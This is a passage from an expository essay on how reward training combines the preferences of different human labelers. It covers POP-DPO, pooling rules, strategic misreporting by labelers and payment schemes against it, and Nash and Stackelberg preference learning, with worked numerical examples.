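where π₀(a) is the probability that the original model would write the answer, π(a) is the probability after training, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. An answer's reward therefore rises when the model becomes more likely to write it.

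POP-DPO works as follows for a question with two answers.

1. Every labeler reports a probability for each answer. Suppose Ada reports 0.9 and 0.1, and Ben reports 0.5 and 0.5.
2. The developer pools these reports with the chosen α. Linear pooling gives 0.7 and 0.3.
3. The algorithm counts the first answer as the winner with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Ordinary DPO would use one labeler's choice here.
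4. The algorithm changes the model to raise the winner's reward relative to the loser's, then repeats this over all the questions.

For a single question, we can work out where this leads. If d is the difference between the two rewards, the average penalty is

−0.7 ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d))) − 0.3 ln(1 / (1 + exp(d))),

which is the logarithmic score for a forecast about who wins. Because that score is proper, the penalty is lowest when the forecast is 0.7, so d = ln(7/3). The trained model's odds of writing the first answer rather than the second are then its original odds times (7/3)^(1/β). With β = 1 they rise by a factor of 2.3, but with β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of about 4,800. A pooled opinion of 0.7 can thus produce a model that almost never writes the second answer.

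When β is small, the choice of pooling rule matters most if different rules put the pooled probability on different sides of one half. For example, one labeler might give the first answer a probability of 0.99 and two others might each give it 0.2, when the original model was equally likely to write either answer.

| Rule | Pooled probability of the first answer | Model's probability of it after training, β = 0.1 |
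|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Geometric | 0.65 | more than 0.99 |
| Lowest probability | 0.95 | more than 0.99 |

The last column counts only the two answers and assumes that training reaches the lowest possible penalty. Real training usually stops earlier, and a change that helps with one question can hurt with another. In this example, a single confident labeler still overrides two moderate ones under every rule in the table except linear pooling.

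With only two answers, the axioms behind linear pooling don't determine which rule to use, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem becomes relevant when the developer combines comparisons among three or more answers. If three labelers are each certain of a different one of the rankings that form the Condorcet cycle, linear pooling gives each comparison in the cycle a probability of 2/3, as it did for the town's experts. To match these figures, a's reward would have to exceed b's, b's exceed c's, and c's exceed a's, each by ln 2, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

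The cycle disappears because each answer must have a single reward, and rewards can always be put in order. Ordinary RLHF would give the same tie if it collected equal numbers of yes-or-no choices from the three labelers, so asking for probabilities isn't needed to remove the cycle.

### Pooled opinions and combined rewards

Park and colleagues also propose a method that first fits a reward function for each labeler and then combines the rewards. The combined reward of answer a is

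R(a) = (1/α) × ln[(exp(αR₁(a)) + ... + exp(αR_N(a))) / N],

and at α = 0 it is the plain average of the labelers' rewards. Their Theorem 4.3 states that this is equivalent to pooling the labelers' opinions with the same α. It assumes the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to any number of answers, in which labeler i's opinion is

Pᵢ(a) = exp(Rᵢ(a)) / Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the sum of exp(Rᵢ) over all the answers.

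The theorem holds for α = 0 but can fail for other values. Suppose Ada's rewards for two answers are ln 9 and 0, and Ben's are both 0. Their opinions are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5).

| | Pooling the opinions | Combining the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| α = 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

At α = 0, the first answer's average reward is ln 3, so its odds are 3 to 1, the same as under geometric pooling. At α = 1, the combined rewards are ln((9 + 1) / 2) = ln 5 for the first answer and ln((1 + 1) / 2) = 0 for the second. The first answer's odds are therefore 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, whereas the average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.70.

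The discrepancy comes from the sums Cᵢ. Since exp(Rᵢ(a)) = CᵢPᵢ(a), combining rewards at α = 1 is the same as averaging the opinions with weights proportional to C₁, ..., C_N. Ada's sum is 9 + 1 = 10 and Ben's is 1 + 1 = 2, so the developer has unintentionally given Ada five times Ben's weight. The combined probability is therefore 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83.

The proof in the paper's appendix replaces all the sums with a single constant C, so the theorem requires the sum of exp(Rᵢ) over the answers to be the same for every labeler. Park and colleagues instead state the condition that the labelers' rewards have a common lower bound (the proof mentions an upper bound). Ada's and Ben's lowest rewards are both 0 and no reward is above ln 9, so they share both bounds, but the theorem still fails for them.

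Subtracting ln 5 from both of Ada's rewards fixes the example. Her values of exp(R) become 1.8 and 0.2, which sum to 2 like Ben's. The averages are then 1.4 and 0.6, and the first answer gets 1.4 / 2 = 0.70. The subtraction doesn't change Ada's choices, which depend only on the difference between her rewards, so no amount of data about her choices can determine which version of her rewards is right. The developer has to pick a convention, as a group does when it decides whether utilities should sum to one or have the same maximum. At α = 0 the convention doesn't matter, because subtracting a constant from all of Ada's rewards lowers every answer's average by the same amount.

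That favours geometric pooling, as does *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which concludes that the best target for a single model serving different types of people is their average reward, corresponding to α = 0. But to find that average, a developer needs information about the annotators as well as their choices. Suppose everyone in one crowd would choose an answer 70% of the time, while half of another crowd would choose it 90% of the time and the other half 50%. If each person makes one choice, the answer wins 70% of the time in both crowds. Geometric pooling should give 0.70 for the first crowd and 0.75 for the second, but the developer can't tell the crowds apart from these choices.

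This is perhaps the best reason to ask labelers for probabilities, since their reports would reveal the difference directly. Asking them to rank three or more answers may be easier. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, such rankings are enough to identify people's differing preferences when each person gives only a little data, but choices between two answers are not.

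Averaging rewards also gives more influence to people who choose consistently. Someone who picks an answer 99% of the time has a reward difference of 4.6, compared with 0.85 for someone who picks it 70% of the time. If Ada always chooses the answer without the spelling mistake, she has more influence than a colleague who is torn between two kinds of medical advice, even if she hardly cares about the mistake.

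### Exaggerating an opinion

Labelers who want to influence the chatbot may not report what they think. In an example from Park and colleagues, a labeler whose honest opinion is (0.6, 0.4) reports (13/15, 2/15) instead. This moves the pooled opinion from (1/3, 2/3) to (0.6, 0.4), which matches her honest opinion.

If a second labeler reports (0.2, 0.8) and the first is honest, the lowest probabilities for the two answers are 0.2 and 0.4, which the lowest-probability rule rescales to 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeler exaggerates, she lowers the 0.4 to 2/15, or about 0.133, and the rescaled probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. She can't raise the lowest probability for her favourite answer, because the other labeler sets it, but she can raise its pooled probability by reporting a lower probability for the alternative.

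The other rules are open to the same tactic, but they require a bigger lie.

| Rule | Result if she is honest | Report she needs to get 0.6 | Highest result she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0.38 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |

Under linear pooling, a labeler can't move the result by more than her share of the weight. Under the other two methods, she can reduce the second answer's pooled probability to zero by giving it zero herself. A developer who chooses a low α to protect minorities therefore also gives the most power to labelers who are willing to exaggerate.

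*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeler can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever data the others provide. A weaker version lets her gain at most a small amount ε. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such methods face a trade-off between encouraging honesty and producing a good model. For example, a method that ignored everyone's reports would be strategyproof, but the reports would be useless.

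When there are only two answers and each labeler wants the result to be as close as possible to her own opinion, the developer can pool the reports in a strategyproof way by taking their median. If three labelers give the first answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the median is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the third labeler claims 0.87 or 1 instead. The median isn't in the family that Park and colleagues consider.

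### Paying for honest reports

Park and colleagues instead keep their pooling rules and charge the labelers. They adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each person pays for the harm her report causes to others. They measure the harm to a labeler as the distance between her opinion and the pooled one.

Linear pooling and squared distances make the calculation easiest to follow. Suppose Ada's honest opinion of the first answer is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2. Without Ada, the pooled opinion would be 0.2 and Ben would lose nothing, so Ada has to pay whatever he loses because of her report.

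| Ada's report | Pooled opinion | Ada's own loss | Ada's payment | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Exaggerating gives Ada the result she wants, but it doubles her total cost. Her cost is the sum of her own loss and Ben's, and the average of their honest opinions minimises that sum. She can therefore do no better than to report her honest opinion, 0.6. The same argument works for larger groups, since each labeler's cost is the sum of everyone's losses minus an amount that she can't affect.

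The scheme depends on matching the distance to the pooling rule. The pooled opinion must be the one with the smallest total distance from the labelers' opinions, so each value of α needs its own measure of distance. For α = 0, Park and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they define in a way that makes the distance from labeler i's opinion to the pooled one

Pᵢ(a) × ln(Pᵢ(a) / P(a)), summed over the answers.

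This is the extra logarithmic penalty that a labeler expects if she forecasts with the pooled opinion instead of her own. The linear pool minimises the total of these penalties, but their theorem requires the geometric pool. If Ada is at 0.9 and Ben at 0.5, the total is smallest at 0.70, while geometric pooling gives 0.75. Under the payment scheme, Ada could lower her cost by reporting about 0.84 instead of 0.9, because the geometric pool of 0.84 and 0.5 is 0.70. Swapping Pᵢ and P in the formula corrects the mistake, and Ada then does best by reporting her true opinion.

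A harder problem is that the scheme assumes labelers care about the pooled opinion. Many people label answers for the money, and someone who doesn't care how the chatbot behaves will want to pay as little as possible. With linear pooling and squared distances, she pays nothing if she reports the average of the others' reports. The scheme then encourages her to guess their opinions instead of stating her own. It also assumes that labelers trade distance from their opinion against money at a known rate, and that they don't collude.

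Even when these assumptions hold, the scheme charges honest dissenters the most. Suppose nine labelers give an answer a probability of 0.2 and a tenth gives it 0.6. With linear pooling and squared distances, the tenth pays 81 times as much as each of the others. A developer could raise all wages by a fixed amount to cover the payments, but labelers with unusual views would still earn less and might leave.

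Other payment schemes don't rely on labelers' interest in the result. The survey mentions output-agreement methods, which pay people when their answers match another person's, and the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Both can reward honest subjective reports when there is no correct answer to check them against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines the more basic question of whether labelers' choices follow the probabilities that reward models assume, and how to motivate labelers so that their choices do.

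### What graded labels add

The proposal still lacks a direct test. Park and colleagues, whose paper was last revised on arXiv in May 2024, train personalised reward models and combine the fitted rewards, but they don't test POP-DPO. Later studies have collected more detailed labels than a plain choice, which gives some idea of how reliable labelers' numbers might be.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants said whether one answer was "much better" or "slightly better" than another, or about the same. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they first marked "slightly better".

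These figures allow a rough conversion from words to probabilities of choosing an answer. Someone who prefers the first answer with probability p each time picks the same side twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If nobody had switched to "about the same", the two rates would correspond to values of p of about 0.85 and 0.71. So the words carry information about strength of preference, but a developer who converted "much better" to 0.99 would greatly overstate it. With only ten people, the exact numbers are unreliable.

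Strong judgements also predict what other people will choose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators grade pairs of answers from −3 to 3. The paper withholds one annotator's grade and uses the others to predict which answer that person preferred. The prediction is more reliable when the other annotators' grades are stronger. But the analysis includes only pairs on which those other annotators all favour the same answer, so it leaves out the cases where a developer most needs pooling, those in which they disagree about which answer is better.

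Whether graded labels produce better models is less clear. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a dataset with four annotations for each pair of answers, each marking the preference as slight or clear. Using these marks raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). Using the level of agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. A reward model trained this way also matched the final score of the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs.

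For a developer with a limited budget, this suggests asking several people which option they prefer rather than asking one person how strongly they prefer it. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the agreement measure uses four people's judgements and each mark of strength comes from only one. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention that few pairs of judgements had different marks to compare.

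Whitfill and Slocum got better results by asking labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs this way, which took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. The researchers then divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale, and trained models to match the scaled amounts.

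In one experiment, labelers compared two small candidate models that differed on only three questions, so they could judge each model as a whole. Training on the amounts selected the model they preferred, or one they liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. Results from full-scale training were more mixed.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
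|---|---|---|
| Model produces the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts of money was hardly better overall at producing the preferred answer, but it did better on the questions that mattered more to the labelers and worse on style. Asking for amounts should have this effect because they can show how much each question matters to a labeler, which probabilities can't do when they sum to one on every question. However, the labelers never paid anything, so the amounts may not reflect what they would actually have paid.

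The method also doesn't settle how to pool different people's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum describe their target as the preferences of a single developer, who uses the labelers as a source of information. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every labeler a similar range, even one who thinks none of the differences matters much. As with utilities, choosing to rescale this way means deciding how much each person should count.

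Other studies collect reports closer to the kind that pooling theory assumes, mainly for tasks where people assign labels instead of choosing between answers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) asked annotators to mark each of eleven possible labels for an image "yes", "no" or "unsure". One of its methods counts "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, then rescales the values to sum to 1. An annotator with one "yes" and two "unsure" marks gets the opinion (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), although she never stated a number. But another of the study's methods counts "unsure" as 1 and would give her a third for each of the three labels.

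Some earlier researchers asked each annotator for the most probable label and its probability, then the next most probable. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) warns that people often find it hard to assign such probabilities accurately, so a developer may still need several annotators per item.

Most developers who want probabilities therefore build them from several people's plain choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, uses the fraction of annotators who prefer an answer. Some evidence suggests that this preserves disagreement. In examples from *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on the full spread of people's labels reproduce that spread, while models trained on one label per item put nearly all their probability on a single answer even where people disagree.

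A developer can do something similar with a single vote per item. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judge models to state what share of people would prefer one answer to another. With only one vote per pair, it rewards the model's stated probability using a quadratic or logarithmic score, so the model does best on average by reporting the true share. Both methods estimate the linear pool of people's probabilities of choosing each answer, so a developer who is content with α = 1 has little need to ask labelers for probabilities.

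Artificial labels avoid the difficulty of asking people, but they can't show how people would respond. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* simulated graded preferences with feedback from language models, and reports that training on them consistently improved results on standard tests. The geometric average in its title is of the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers, not of labelers' opinions. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get such grades from a language model: asking it the same question repeatedly and averaging its choices, asking it for a number, or reading off the probabilities it gives to the words for each choice. The three can give different grades for the same model and pair of answers, so the question of what a labeler's 0.9 means applies to artificial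 labelers too.

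## Repeated averaging among models with different preferences

A developer who pools labelers' judgements chooses a pooling rule and then trains one model. Pooling can also happen without a chosen rule, when several organisations train separate models and each keeps its own close to the others. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) works out the rule that results. The process resembles Lehrer and Wagner's repeated averaging, but it averages the logarithms of probabilities, and in every round each organisation also pushes its model towards the answers it prefers.

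Suppose a regional flood agency and two towns each train a chatbot on the judgements of their own labelers, and consider one question with three possible answers. A chatbot's policy is the list of probabilities with which it gives each answer. In every round, each organisation retrains its chatbot to make the following as large as possible:

average quality of its answers − β × distance from the reference.

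The reference is a policy that the chatbot has to stay close to. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference, so researchers call the second term the KL penalty. The positive number β, called the temperature, determines how heavily moving away is penalised. An answer's quality is the probability that the organisation's labelers prefer it to an answer drawn from another policy, the challenger.

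The best new policy gives each answer y the probability

c × reference(y) × exp(quality(y) / β),

where c rescales the results to sum to one. As with POP-DPO, a small β turns a modest difference in quality into a large difference in probability.

An organisation can use a fixed reference, such as its original chatbot, or a weighted average of the current policies of the chatbots it follows, including its own. It can choose the challenger in the same way. Averaging the challengers involves linear pooling, because meeting several challengers at random is the same as meeting one whose probabilities are the arithmetic average of theirs. But averaging the references involves geometric pooling, because a weighted sum of KL penalties for moving away from several policies equals the penalty for moving away from their geometric average, plus a constant.

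### Influence

In Vojnović's main example, which has one central model and two others, the organisations give one another these weights.

| | Weight for the agency | Weight for town 1 | Weight for town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Town 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Town 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

This attention matrix has the same role as Lehrer and Wagner's table of respect weights. An organisation's influence is its stationary weight, which we calculate in the same way as a consensual weight. The agency's influence is 2/8 and each town's is 3/8.

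If the labelers had no preferences, repeated averaging would bring all three chatbots to the geometric pool of their original policies, with the influences as weights. If there were only two answers, and the agency's chatbot initially gave the first a probability of 0.8 while the towns' chatbots gave it 0.2, all three would end up giving it 0.33. Repeated linear averaging with the same matrix would bring them to 0.35.

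The weights record which models each organisation uses in training and need not reflect respect for anyone's judgement, so they are closer to French's measures of power. Influence can also be very unequal in a large network. Suppose many organisations follow one central model, and each gives it twice as much weight as the central model gives all of them together. The central model then has two thirds of the influence, however many followers it has.

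### A strong minority and a mild majority

The labelers' preferences in the example correspond to these rewards.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each town | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agency's labelers would choose answer 1 over answer 2 in 99.8% of comparisons, and the towns' labelers would choose answer 2 in 73%.

Suppose first that the reference is averaged but the quality scores are fixed, and that each organisation uses its rewards as the scores. All temperatures are 1, and every chatbot starts by giving the three answers equal probability. The table shows how the log odds of answer 1 against answer 2 change.

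| Round | Agency | Each town | Average weighted by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7.80 | −0.60 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 8.76 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 9.55 | 0.82 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 14.06 | 5.31 | 7.50 |

In the second round, a town's reference has log odds of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. The town's own rewards then subtract 1, which leaves −0.6. By the tenth round, the towns' chatbots give answer 1 about 200 times as often as answer 2, although the towns' labelers prefer answer 2.

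The last column rises by 0.75 in every round. Averaging doesn't change the influence-weighted log odds, just as it doesn't change the consensus in Lehrer and Wagner's method, so only the rewards can move them. The agency adds 2/8 × 6 = 1.5 in favour of answer 1, and the towns together add 6/8 × 1 = 0.75 in favour of answer 2. Vojnović proves that with any number of organisations, all the chatbots come to give almost nothing but the answer with the highest value of

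(π₁/β₁) × R₁(y) + ... + (πₙ/βₙ) × Rₙ(y),

where πᵢ is organisation i's influence, βᵢ its temperature and Rᵢ its reward function. The original policies stop mattering unless two answers tie for first place. In Lehrer and Wagner's method, by contrast, the original opinions are all that the weights apply to.

An organisation that trains cautiously, with a high temperature, moves its model less in each round. If the agency raised its temperature from 1 to 4, its contribution would fall from 1.5 to 0.375 and answer 2 would win. An organisation can also gain weight by multiplying its rewards, and the others may be unable to inspect them. If everyone had to rescale their rewards to run from 0 to 1, answer 2 would win by 0.75 to 0.25. This is the old problem of comparing utilities, and here a setting in one organisation's training code can determine the comparison.

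Suppose the challenger is averaged too, and quality is again the probability of winning a comparison. However large the agency's rewards are, its labelers can't prefer answer 1 more than 100% of the time, which is 0.5 above an even chance, so the agency contributes at most 2/8 × 0.5 = 0.125 in favor of answer 1. The towns prefer answer 2 in 73% of comparisons and contribute 6/8 × 0.23 = 0.17 in its favor, so answer 2 beats answer 1. It also beats answer 3, and in this example all three chatbots concentrate on it.

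Vojnović calls this rule ordinal because it uses only comparisons. Unlike majority voting, it takes account of how often each organisation's labelers prefer an answer. If the towns' labelers had chosen answer 2 over answer 1 only 60% of the time, they would have contributed 0.075 and lost to the agency.

The two results differ because the first calculation used raw rewards, which the theorem allows, instead of probabilities of winning. The difference does not come from using a fixed challenger in one case and an averaged one in the other. If quality had been the probability of beating a fixed challenger, answer 2 would have won in the first case too, whatever fixed challengers the organisations had chosen. For instance, with a challenger that gives each answer equally often, the weighted scores are 0.54 for answer 2 and 0.49 for answer 1. An organisation that wants to know whether a strong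 minority will prevail should therefore first check whether anything limits the size of the scores.

The result changes again if the agency stops retraining and the towns continue to follow it. Suppose the agency has trained its chatbot once, which gave log odds of 6 for answer 1 against answer 2, and the reward scores are fixed. A town's log odds must then satisfy x = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8x − 1, so x = 1. Each town's chatbot settles at a probability of 0.71 for answer 1 and 0.26 for answer 2. The effect of the towns' own preferences is multiplied by five, because each town gives the agency a fifth of its weight, but the agency's preferred answer is still the most likely.

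### An experiment with three language models

Vojnović tested the weighted sum of rewards with three copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The questions came from HelpSteer2, a dataset with two answers to each question and people's ratings of both. Vojnović trained the central copy towards helpfulness and the other two towards complexity and verbosity, using the ratings as rewards after rescaling them so that each quality had the same average and spread. In every round, each model used the geometric average of its neighbours' policies as its reference.

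In one version, the central model had an influence of only 1/4 but a temperature of 1/4, so its weight was 1 and the others' weights were 3/8 each. In the other version, the temperatures were equal and the central model had an influence of 0.70. The weighted and unweighted sums of the ratings favoured different answers on slightly more than half of the 400 questions. In both versions, the geometric pool of the three policies initially favoured the weighted sum's answer on fewer than half of those questions. After 25 rounds, it did so on 94% of them in the first version and 93% in the second.

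This is good evidence that the formula can hold under approximate training, which its proof doesn't cover. But the policies include only the two rated answers, so the experiment measures which one a model makes more probable, not what it would write. Training made both answers less probable. The test also reused the training questions. When Vojnović tried an update based on direct preference optimisation, the method behind POP-DPO, the pool followed the weighted sum no better than the unweighted one. The experiment used only fixed reward scores, so it doesn't test the result in which the majority's answer wins.

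### Rewards fitted to everyone's comparisons

Ordinary RLHF combines people's comparisons before it calculates rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what this does when labelers differ in ways the reward model can't detect, such as income. They called these differences hidden context. If labelers see every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of winning a comparison.

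Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the developer trains it to mention the grant less often. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of utility when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 20% gain 20 units when it mentions the grant. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 4 units, against 0.8 for leaving it out, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons.

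Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single reward, so that the developer could detect disagreement from a wide range. They tried this on data in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Avoiding answers with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

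Their theorem assumes that labelers see all pairs equally often. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, used a Condorcet cycle to show how much the theorem depends on this assumption. Suppose 40% of labelers rank three answers abc, 35% bca and 25% cab. Then a beats b in 65% of comparisons, b beats c in 75%, and c beats a in 60%.

| Pairs that labelers compare | Answer with the highest reward |
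|---|---|
| a with b, and b with c | a |
| b with c, and c with a | b |
| c with a, and a with b | c |
| All three pairs equally often | b |

Whoever selects the comparisons can therefore choose the winner without changing anyone's preferences. The developer has a stronger version of the power held by the chair of the town's first committee, since the developer may use it without noticing.

### Maximal lotteries

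Some rules avoid this dependence by using the probability of winning for every pair, regardless of how often labelers compared it. One such rule uses a maximal lottery, which is a random choice among the answers that has at least an even chance of winning against any other way of choosing. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965. In the example, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Against a, it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5, counting two identical answers as an even chance. A maximal lottery always exists, and when one answer beats every other in a majority of comparisons, the lottery always selects it.

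Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses training to look for such a lottery. Two policies compete to produce the answer that people prefer, each with a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery.

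Pásztor and colleagues instead let the policies move in turn, in what economists call a Stackelberg game. A leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The leader therefore learns to give the answer that is hardest to beat. In the example, that answer is a, which loses 60% of comparisons with its strongest rival, while b loses 65% and c loses 75% against theirs. The follower replies to a with c, to b with a and to c with b.

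| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labelers who rank it first | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| RLHF, all pairs equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Stackelberg leader | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows leave out the KL penalties. Although both methods start from the same preferences, RLHF always gives b, the option that the Nash policy gives least often.

Maximal lotteries also appear in Vojnović's network when both the reference and the challenger are averaged. If no answer wins all the influence-weighted comparisons, the chatbots' policies may never settle. But if we take the geometric pool of their policies in each round, the average of these pools over many rounds is close to a maximal lottery. The pool in a single round can be far from that lottery, and the organisations' chatbots may never have it as their policy.

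At a temperature of 15, the theorem's long-run bound for the example with the agency and the towns is that the average wins at least a fraction 0.5 − 0.57 of its comparisons. This is negative, so it guarantees nothing. In a simulation, the chatbots disagreed much less than the bound allowed. Using the simulated level of disagreement would reduce the 0.57 to about 0.11.

### One answer or a spread of answers

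A chatbot could give everyone the same pooled answer, or it could give different answers about as often as people favour them. Maximal lotteries are sometimes random, but their probabilities don't match the share of people who favour each answer. In the example, 35% of labelers rank b first, but the lottery gives it 20% of the time. When there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer one, the lottery always gives that one. So the proposal by Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) to make maximal lotteries the target of alignment is more about fair competition between answers than about representing everyone.

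The averaged reference in Vojnović's network pushes the chatbots towards one answer, because small advantages accumulate from round to round. If the organisations' rewards differed by only 0.01 on balance instead of 0.75, the chatbots would still concentrate on one answer, but more slowly. Giving each organisation's original policy some weight in the reference prevents this. With half the weight on an original policy that treats the answers equally, the geometric pool in the first calculation would settle at odds of about 4.5 to 1 for answer 1 against answer 2.

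With an entirely fixed reference and an averaged challenger, the organisations' policies generally stay different, and no answer disappears. If the reference gives each of three answers a probability of 1/3 and the temperature is 1, every answer keeps a probability of at least 0.12. At a temperature of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is only about one in 66,000. The remaining spread depends on the original model and the temperature, so it needn't match the spread of people's views. A developer who wants the two to match has to train for that directly, and the 2025 experiments with full distributions of labels suggest this can work.

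Matching people's views is a reasonable aim when a model simulates a survey, but a resident who asks whether to evacuate shouldn't get a random draw from public opinion. Pásztor and colleagues likewise object to random policies where users need consistency. They also point out that a user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. Suppose the three rankings in the Condorcet cycle are equally common and a user's favourite is *a*. With independent draws from the Nash policy, the user sees *a* within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. If the follower responds to each rejected answer, these figures rise to 67% and 100%, because the follower goes round the cycle.

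They tested the methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on HelpSteer2, with a model of people's preferences as the judge. The judge preferred the leader's answers to those of a model trained by Nash learning in 50.3% of comparisons, and both beat an RLHF model about 61% of the time. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the leader's single answer to the Nash policy's mixture. The improvement came from the follower's second attempt, which the judge preferred to the leader's answer in 60.5% of comparisons. When the Nash-trained model was asked to improve its own answer, the judge preferred the new answer only 49.3% of the time.

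In a larger experiment, with a model of eight billion parameters, the follower's second answer did better than the leader's when GPT-4 was the judge, but was less likely to follow the user's instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of another model, the follower won 44.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, and the leader won 35.0%. On a test of whether answers obey checkable instructions, such as a limit on length, the follower scored 61.9% and the leader 71.7%.
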